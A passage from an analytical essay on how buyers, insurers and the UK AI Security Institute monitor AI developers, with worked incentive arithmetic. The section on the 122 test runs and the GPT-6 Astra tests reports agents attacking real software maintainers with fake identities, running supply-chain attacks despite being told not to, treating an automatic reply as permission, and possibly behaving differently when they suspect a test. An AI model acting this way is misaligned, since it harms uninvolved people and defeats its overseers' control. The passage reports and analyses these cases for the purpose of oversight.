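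### What the ruling does to other developers

Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

I think this worry is justified even if the Pentagon had good reasons to stop buying Claude. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them. Suppose a limit on military use is worth $50 million to a developer, in reputation and easier recruitment. If keeping the limit brings a 2 percent chance of a designation that would cost $3 billion, the expected loss is $60 million, so the developer would drop the limit without the Pentagon having to ask.

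The dispute also shows a gap in the monitoring test, which predicts who will scrutinise a developer but not what they will ask for. The limit on surveillance protected Americans who were not party to the contract. It restricted the department without obviously benefiting it, so the department gained from its removal. The department's interests were closer to the public's on autonomous weapons, since an unreliable weapon can also kill the soldiers using it, but the department still wanted to judge that risk itself.

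A company could also examine an AI agent carefully and still ask for a version that is worse for everyone else. A lender might want an agent that pressures people to repay their debts, and a shop might want one that flatters customers into spending more.

### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

Corporate pressure for more safety is easier to find in cybersecurity. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He complained that software companies were putting the quick release of new features ahead of security. Many large organisations depend on the same few online services, so one break-in can affect them all. Attacks on JPMorgan's suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to cut some suppliers off from its systems.

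One of Opet's examples was an AI tool that organises people's calendars and connects to company email. Anyone who broke into the tool could also access the email. He asked suppliers to put security ahead of new features and to switch on protections by default.

JPMorgan could have made these demands privately. An open letter makes more sense as a way to raise p, because a supplier that can refuse one bank will find it harder to refuse 50. The other 49 would free-ride on the letter, but a break-in could cost JPMorgan so much that the letter was worth writing anyway. The letter set no deadline, and it is hard to tell whether any supplier changed its product as a result.

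Supervisors give banks a further reason to check their suppliers. American federal bank regulators issued guidance in June 2023 that holds a bank as responsible for work it gives to a supplier as for work it does itself. The bank should investigate the supplier, negotiate suitable terms and monitor it afterwards. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires contracts for critical services to let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier. These rules raise s, because a bank that checks its suppliers avoids trouble with its supervisor even if the suppliers never change.

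### How closely buyers look

Even buyers with expert staff and strict rules may not fully understand what they have bought. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). A third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17 percent in 2022. Only 34 percent of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 percent said they partly understood it. Firms may have overstated their understanding because they were answering their own regulators. The survey is two years old, and it does not show which contract terms firms obtained.

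Public buyers may do less checking. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed a small group of employees in seven American cities. They found that cities often acquired AI outside the normal purchasing process, for example because a tool was free or cheap. A vendor questionnaire doesn't help if nobody is required to send it, and a city has little reason to spend $5,000 checking a $500 tool. The interviews can't show how often AI bypasses the purchasing process elsewhere.

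The AI security incidents of summer 2026 were a chance to see whether large customers would act. No large customer seems to have publicly suspended its use of OpenAI's models or demanded new terms after the Hugging Face breach. Some may have done so privately; companies rarely publish their contracts or complaints to suppliers.

After the Pentagon's measures in March, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Military contractors began to assess how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had reason to stress the damage because it was asking a court for protection, but the government did not dispute its account of how contractors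 responded.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the designation threatened customers' own contracts, while the breach mainly harmed Hugging Face. But the evidence is uneven, because Anthropic's lawsuit made its customers' reactions public. California's suit against OpenAI might reveal how OpenAI's customers reacted. If their messages from July and August contain many demands for better containment, this section gives large buyers too little credit.

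### Which risks buyers leave out

A buyer has good reason to watch for leaked secrets, unreliable answers and lawsuits, which its insurer may also ask about, but much less reason to watch for harm to strangers who can't sue it. An indemnity from the supplier can even weaken the buyer's interest in harm to people who can sue, because the supplier will pay. This does little damage if the supplier takes more care in response, but a cap on the indemnity limits its incentive to do so.

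A company worth $800 billion would lose all its value if AI killed everyone, so reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth $8 billion to its owners. If the company had a 1-in-10,000 chance of achieving that reduction, it should be willing to spend up to $800,000 trying.

But employees make the decision, not owners. A purchasing manager may lose her job for letting a supplier leak customer records, but nobody will fire her for failing to ask how the supplier tests for dangerous capabilities. If she delays a useful product to find out, her colleagues will complain. She could lose her life in a catastrophe, but so could any other citizen. She is more likely than most citizens to get an answer from a developer, and adding the question to a form she already sends would take almost no effort, though she would still need to know what a good answer looked like.

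### When small users benefit

Small users benefit from a large customer's demands when improving the product for everyone costs the developer less than building a separate version for that customer. Suppose a bank will sign a contract only if the developer tightens access to stored conversations. If making the change for all users costs $1 million and running a separate system for the bank costs $2 million, the developer will make it for everyone, and millions of people will get better protection. If the separate system costs only $500,000, the developer will build that instead, and other users will get no added protection.

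Fixes to shared software are therefore the most likely to reach small users, while a company can easily limit contractual promises to certain customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given better terms to the customers best able to protect themselves. When Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train models on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, it exempted business customers. OpenAI's 2023 promise to cover the legal costs of copyright claims applied to businesses and developers, not to people using the free version of ChatGPT.

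Small users can sometimes copy what large ones have learned. If a bank published its questionnaire and the developer's answers, a ten-person firm could use them with little effort, though developers often insist on confidentiality. A large customer's decision to leave a supplier is also informative, but only if others know the reason. The partner that stopped using Claude in its work with the Food and Drug Administration was reacting to a political dispute, so a small firm would have been wrong to take the decision as a warning about the model's quality.

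## Insurers and their exclusions for AI

When a company buys liability insurance, its insurer takes on part of the cost of any harm the company does to others. An insurer that covers thousands of companies may therefore have more at stake in the safety of one AI model than any of its customers do. During 2026, however, many American insurers got permission to stop covering harm from generative AI.

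### How an insurer monitors

Suppose 5,000 businesses use the same AI agent, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of facing a $200,000 claim because of it. Each business expects to lose $2,000 a year, so none would spend $300,000 on testing the agent. An insurer that covers them all expects to pay $10 million a year. If the tests showed how to prevent a tenth of the claims, the insurer would save $1 million a year. In the monitoring test (pB + s > c), pooling the risks greatly raises B without raising c.

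Before selling a policy, an insurer can ask how the customer uses AI. It can charge less if the customer has certain safeguards, send someone to inspect them, and exclude uses it considers too dangerous. It then learns from claims what goes wrong, so it can ask better questions the next year.

Suppose one company could install a safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and lowers its expected claims by $150,000. It would install the safeguard if it were uninsured, but not if it had full insurance at a fixed premium, because the insurer would get all the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer can solve the problem by cutting the premium by $125,000 if the company installs the safeguard, which leaves each of them $25,000 better off. But the insurer has to check that the safeguard is in place. If checking costs $60,000, which is more than their combined gain of $50,000, the company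 goes without the safeguard.

Most insurers seem to check very little about how their customers use AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that insurers collected little data on it. Beazley, one of the exceptions, asks about AI governance as a condition of cover.

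Insurers may already be exposed to these risks without having examined them. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reported a study's estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be "silent", meaning it comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The study is by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so has a reason to emphasize this exposure.

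### The exclusions

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

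The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for other policies, including those that protect directors. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover if someone suing it merely claims that AI was involved.

American insurers usually need state regulators' approval to add AI exclusions to their policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for such exclusions, according to CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

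These approvals allow insurers to use the exclusions but don't show whether they have done so. AIG adopts Verisk's forms automatically but told regulators it had no plans to use the exclusions. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Nobody seems to have published a count since then. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market with no clear standard. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Lucas, who was writing for insurance brokers, added that most of their clients hadn't checked their cover. Many business policies renew on 1 January, so the extent of the exclusions should be clearer in early 2027.

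Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it would naturally prefer cover to remain available, but an insurer can't easily ignore a broker with so many clients.

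An exclusion removes the insurer's reason to monitor, because the insurer no longer pays for the harm. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal". Exclusions can still help, because a company without cover bears its own losses again and would install the safeguard in the example. But a small company may not know the safeguard exists, and it may go bankrupt before paying everyone it harmed.

### Thousands of claims at once

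The best-known explanation for the exclusions is that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. It comes from a broker, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, rather than from the insurers' filings. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, he told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that led to "1,000 or 10,000 losses". AIG told the Illinois regulator, more vaguely, that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase.

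Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will hardly ever face more than 130. If every customer instead relies on the same model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails. Adding customers would only increase this insurer's possible loss, and would not make its results more predictable the way adding loans could for Diamond's bank.

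I doubt this is the whole explanation. An insurer could limit its exposure by capping what it pays for AI claims or by choosing customers who use different models. Several of Verisk's exclusions also apply to one-off losses that insurers could absorb, such as a defamation claim over a single chatbot answer. A lack of data on what AI claims cost is probably at least as important.

The shared model should also make monitoring more worthwhile, since testing it once could protect all 10,000 customers. But if the developer isn't one of those customers, it doesn't have to give the insurer access.

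### The firms that sell AI cover

A few firms insure AI risks explicitly, and some test the AI first.

| Seller | What it checks | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer, and pays if the model falls short | $50 million |
| Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers | Tests the model before covering it | $25 million |
| AIUC | Requires certification against its AIUC-1 standard, with quarterly outside tests | $50 million |

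ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* reports that Armilla may refuse to cover medical diagnosis or mental health uses. Developers can learn more from that kind of exclusion than from Verisk's, because it shows which uses an expert considers too risky.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes how a company obtains AIUC's certificate. Auditors agree on which product to examine and collect evidence about how the company runs it. Testers then look for invented facts, unsafe use of tools and weaknesses attackers could exploit. The company deals with the problems they find before it receives the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that BSI, a British standards organisation, audits the company's policies and controls as part of the process.

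If this description is accurate, the prospect of a certificate makes companies fix at least some faults. But both pages promote the scheme, and careful companies are probably the most likely to apply. AIUC could provide better evidence by publishing how often agents fail their first tests and how often they fail the same tests a year later. Comparing those results with the results of similar uninsured agents would help show whether insurance made the difference.

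AIUC also has mixed incentives because it wrote the standard and sells the insurance that depends on it. It loses customers if the standard is strict, but it loses money if the standard is lax and certified agents cause losses. An auditor who sells only certificates has much less to lose from a bad certificate.

Ordinary insurance for executives could also enforce promises about AI. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover directors if staff had reported a safety problem under the White House accord. This would attach a penalty to the voluntary accord, but it would give executives a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems.

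### Whether insurers make good regulators

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of what safety regulators do, and sometimes do it better. Insurers see claims from many customers and lose money when they misjudge a risk. A customer who ignores an insurer's advice may have to pay more or go without cover.

Fire insurers, for example, founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 and shared the cost of work that none of them had enough reason to do alone. American states and cities still turn its model codes into law.

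Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers seldom regulate as well as this theory suggests. Insurers often find it cheaper to set premiums by crude measures, such as a customer's industry and past claims, than to work out how to make the customer safer. A customer that becomes safer can also switch insurers, and rivals can copy what a careful insurer learns. Suppose an insurer with 5 percent of the market spends $1 million finding a fix that saves the whole industry $10 million. Its share of the saving is only $500,000, so it would do better to wait for someone else to find it.

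The record of cyber insurance supports the sceptics. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, summarised by CSIS, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped to finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransom payments.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic about the same market. Cyber insurance also began with very little cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They expect AI insurance to grow similarly and think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. This is consistent with Abraham's earlier scepticism, because insurers can pay for a great deal of harm without preventing much of it.

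I think the sceptics have the stronger case on AI so far, because most insurers don't know enough about their customers' AI to tell them how to use it more safely. CSIS is more hopeful that licensed independent verifiers could supply this knowledge. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

### Harm that never becomes a claim

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Suppose a $100,000 safeguard would prevent an insured company from causing $150,000 of harm to strangers, but the victims could prove the company was at fault for only a third of that harm. The safeguard would lower expected claims by $50,000, so neither the company nor its insurer would have a financial reason to pay for it.

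Proving fault may be especially hard with AI because people often can't tell why a model made a decision. Many scholars therefore favour strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it would greatly increase duplicated insurance and the extra cost to them could exceed the benefit of greater safety.

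Contracts can also shift losses to parties that have no power to monitor the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, though it covers some intellectual property claims separately. Most other losses therefore stay with the business that used the model, whose insurer has a reason to inspect the model but no right to do so. OpenAI's own insurers are better placed to demand access, but they have less to lose.

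### Losses larger than the developer

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told The Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover doesn't exist.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion a year, but it would save the developer only $250 million, so the developer would not install it.

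An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million has even less financial incentive to prevent this disaster. Its expected payout is $300,000 a year, so it would not spend more than that on prevention. It would have no financial incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Nuclear power presented a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover American reactors on terms that power companies could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the present system, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance pays, all operators contribute to a second layer of coverage. The law also caps the industry's total liability, so operators don't pay for losses above the cap.

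The second layer gives each operator a stake in its competitors' safety. If five AI developers shared responsibility for a $20 billion layer, each would owe $4 billion after a disaster at any one of them. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that one of the other four caused such a disaster, each developer would owe an average of $40 million a year for its competitors' disasters. Each would have good reason to press the others to be careful, and would understand their work far better than an ordinary insurer could.

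*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC's July 2026 report with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches an arrangement like this. CSIS says the arrangement would combine about $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The report warns that the federal scheme for terrorism insurance is in practice a subsidy, and that a similar scheme for AI could give developers less reason to take care.

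AI would be harder to insure in this way than nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, so it is usually clear which operator is responsible for an accident. A faulty AI model might lead to losses at thousands of businesses that had each adapted it differently, and their insurers could spend years arguing over whether the model caused them. Developers would also be reluctant to show competitors how their models work. The nuclear industry has never had to rely on insurance alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can shut down an unsafe one before it causes harm.

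## The UK AI Security Institute as the public's monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a taxpayer-funded body that tests the most capable AI models, often before developers release them. Neither AISI nor any other British agency can shut down a dangerous model the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. Unlike a liability insurer, AISI exists to study serious risks no matter who would be harmed. In 2026 it caught AI agents acting against strangers on the internet, and it warned the prime minister that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

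### What each resident pays

Downs doubted that a state could force its citizens to be well informed. But it can easily tax them to pay a few experts to be informed on their behalf, so that nobody can leave the cost to others. Those experts can then test each model once for all 69 million UK residents.

AISI costs each UK resident very little. In October 2025, the government's science department planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, or about 87 pence per resident (DSIT, 2025). The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the extra money is spread over three years, AISI will receive £100 million a year, or about £1.45 per resident. If AISI spends the extra money in one year, the cost that year will be £2.61 per resident.

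At $45 an hour, the rate in the earlier examples, £1.45 is worth about two and a half minutes of a resident's time. If a statistical life is worth $13 million, AISI would repay £100 million a year by preventing about ten deaths a year. It is hard to tell whether it prevents that many, but ten is a low threshold for a body that studies biological weapons.

If AISI finds a flaw and a developer fixes it, users in France and Brazil are safer too, though they pay nothing for AISI. Olson's reasoning also applies to governments, and it suggests that most would leave the testing to Britain. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, gives its own testing center $10 million a year, or about 3 cents per American.

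### What AISI tests and what it can require

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with no separate legal status. It has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 models and has access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. Its staff study whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit other crimes, and whether agents might cause harm on their own. They also run large experiments on how AI models persuade people. AISI publishes some of its results and gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, so other evaluators don't have to build their own.

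Developers let AISI switch off some of the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI can therefore find out what a model can do when the filters fail, which a reporter or an ordinary customer usually can't. But AISI can't force a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

Voluntary access worked badly at first. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs complained in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at an international summit the previous November. Access has since improved. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in 2026 that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had anything similar, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

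When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. That makes sense for a tool that helps doctors read scans, because a health regulator already knows what can go wrong, but less sense for a model that could attack a stranger's computer during testing, before it has any users. Narayan has since said he would consider making pre-release tests compulsory if that would help keep the public safe.

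A better argument for voluntary access is that a developer may show more to a partner than to an inspector who could fine it. AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner". A law would have to list what developers must provide, and the developers' lawyers might make sure they provided nothing else. Confidentiality also helps, because developers would be reluctant to share unreleased models if their secrets might leak, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. A published test may also end up in the training data of the next model, which would then pass without being any safer.

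### The 122 runs

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a computer that was running AI agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI had set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and run it 122 times. The agents had internet access, which they needed to download tools, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

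In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the exercise within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and Sol in one of its 35. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, though others broke the rules when they had everything they needed. The results are good evidence that such behaviour can happen, but not a reliable estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere.

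The incident is awkward for anyone who relies on AISI as the public's monitor, because AISI itself put members of the public at risk. It never told the agents not to deceive outsiders. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The behaviour went on for three days before a general security alarm detected it. The maintainer, who had no part in the exercise, provided some of the best protection. AISI's £1.45 per resident doesn't include the time of people like him or the risk to their projects.

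AISI reported the incident to GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and helped it remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. It began tightening the agents' internet access, building a system to monitor tests as they run, and searching old tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, the group that assessed the Hugging Face breach. These changes applied to AISI's own methods, not to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, though AISI was working with both developers to investigate further.

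The report may have helped AISI get more money. The government announced the extra £120 million less than three months after the incident, but Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents by then, and ministers might have acted even without AISI's incident.

### GPT-6 Astra before and after its release

For its next test of this kind, AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole exercise, including the internet, so no agent could reach a real person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, tested whether agents would tamper with software outside the exercise that other people relied on. The agents again had a hacking exercise to complete and no filters.

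GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally when AISI rewrote the instructions to forbid outside targets. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. This finding could be useful to companies that leave agents running overnight with a similar automatic reply.

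AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. An agent might attack more freely because it knows that nothing is real, or behave better because it suspects a test. The 29.2 percent figure is therefore more useful for comparing models in the same exercise than for predicting what Astra would do in real use. Even the comparison could mislead if some models recognise a simulation more easily than others.

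OpenAI had reached a more reassuring conclusion in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which claimed that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 tasks raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both findings can be true, because Astra may be safer on a typical task and more dangerous on a hard security task with its filters off. A customer who read only OpenAI's summary would learn about just the first possibility, which is a good reason to pay for an outside tester.

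AISI tested Astra before its release but published its report more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI did release it with the filters designed to block this kind of attack turned on. AISI thought developers might also need to isolate and monitor their agents, and that these precautions could become less reliable as models improve.

The pattern was similar in December. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate way in, and expected it to challenge models for months. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only five hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI published the result on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI began selling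 the model. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an early version and that the public version had stronger safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, used the result to urge organisations to take systems offline if they don't need the internet and to fix weaknesses within hours. It said the test did not prove that AI could break into any well-defended company or get past a capable security team. The test measured what the models could do, not whether they would obey instructions, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem that AISI reported in September.

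### What the prime minister did

AISI has so far had its strongest effect on its own government. On 30 November it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more powerful systems. They also stressed that they were highly uncertain.

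Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee that day. 10 Downing Street said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Its principles would include letting independent experts check how developers manage risks. He also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research.

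An institute that can't give orders can still have a fairly high p in the monitoring test (pB + s > c) if a prime minister listens to it. A volunteer with the same results would have struggled to get a meeting. But Burnham only asked companies to be open and to work with AISI, and a G20 agreement may take a year or more and might not be binding.

Anthropic announced the same day that it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to improve safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham had spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two days earlier. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the conversation may have had no effect.

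### Three government designs

Britain, the United States and the European Union have given their monitors very different tools.

| Body | Access | Power over developers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | None of its own | Publishes selected results |
| US center for testing AI | Voluntary agreements | None of its own | Stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 |
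| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access to models | Can seek fixes and fines | Must protect trade secrets |

The American center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the center had less than a third of AISI's staff but some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic each listed several weaknesses that AISI had found in their recent models and none that the American center had found. Developers choose what to list, so these lists may understate the center's work.

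The American government showed in 2026 that it can restrict models, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But according to Transformer, the center played only a minor part in these decisions, even though it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the government acted. Officials and business leaders with access to the president had much more influence. A government that has both the power to restrict models and the experts to test them may still not consult those experts when it decides what to do.

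The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a dangerous model, so the Office doesn't have to rely only on its own monitoring.

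Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion, and letting inspectors examine a model would delay its release and lose the developer $100 million. If AISI asked, the developer could refuse and suffer only some bad publicity. If the AI Office asked and refusing carried a 10 percent chance of the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, the expected penalty would be $150 million, so the developer would cooperate.

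But the threat of a fine doesn't help an inspector who can't recognise a dangerous model, and people who can are expensive to hire. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress such experts could easily earn more in private companies. The best public monitor would probably combine the EU's powers with AISI's staff.

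### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also volunteered to let outsiders in. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but are employed by an outside organisation. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see things that a test before release would miss. An evaluator working inside OpenAI, for example, might have noticed its agents' unauthorised message boards before the attack on Hugging Face.

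The arrangement is weak because the company still controls it. Developers can limit evaluators' access and skip their evaluations, as the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out. An evaluator who expects to lose her access after a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one. The pledges would be more useful if evaluators could publish without the company's permission and the company couldn't end the arrangement soon after unfavorable findings.

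Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing is for if developers hire their own evaluators. One answer is that AISI can compare every company's models by giving them the same exercise, as it did with Mythos 5 and Sol, whereas an evaluator inside Anthropic can't tell whether OpenAI's models are worse.

### Who watches AISI

In 2026, AISI published embarrassing findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI within two months, and OpenAI still gave it an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that AISI is not lenient with developers, even though it depends on them for access. But outsiders can judge only what AISI publishes, and they would be unlikely to find out if it softened or withheld a report to protect its access.

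The British government also wants other things from these companies. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a government biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits aren't for AISI, and they probably cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide. Still, a minister who hopes to keep the credits has a reason to prefer gentle criticism of the companies. Britain's access to models may also depend on Washington, since AISI began testing the latest ones in October after working with the US government as well as developers.

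Staff who move between developers and government raise a similar worry. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was the American center's head of AI safety about two months before he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. This is a mild case, because the board's job is to oversee the company, but an official who hopes for a job with a developer may hesitate to offend it. Banning such moves would make qualified testers harder to recruit, since hardly anyone learns to test frontier models without working for a developer or alongside one. A waiting period between jobs would be a reasonable compromise if the government paid people enough to accept it.

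Politicians can change what a monitor does more quickly than developers can. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the science secretary announced a new name at a security conference. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the name better reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by faulty software pays the same £1.45, but that focus gives them little protection. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

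The American center has had much more trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. His replacement left within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Supporters of this arrangement thought it might bring the center more influence and money. Critics feared that the White House would alter or hide findings the industry disliked, and the public would have trouble checking because the center had already stopped publishing its assessments.

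A law could protect a monitor from some of this by fixing its duties and requiring it to publish. A House committee unanimously backed a bill to write the American center into law and raise its funding to $20 million. AISI has no such law to protect it, so a less sympathetic prime minister could ignore its warnings or ask it to stop making them in public.

### Whether citizens watch less

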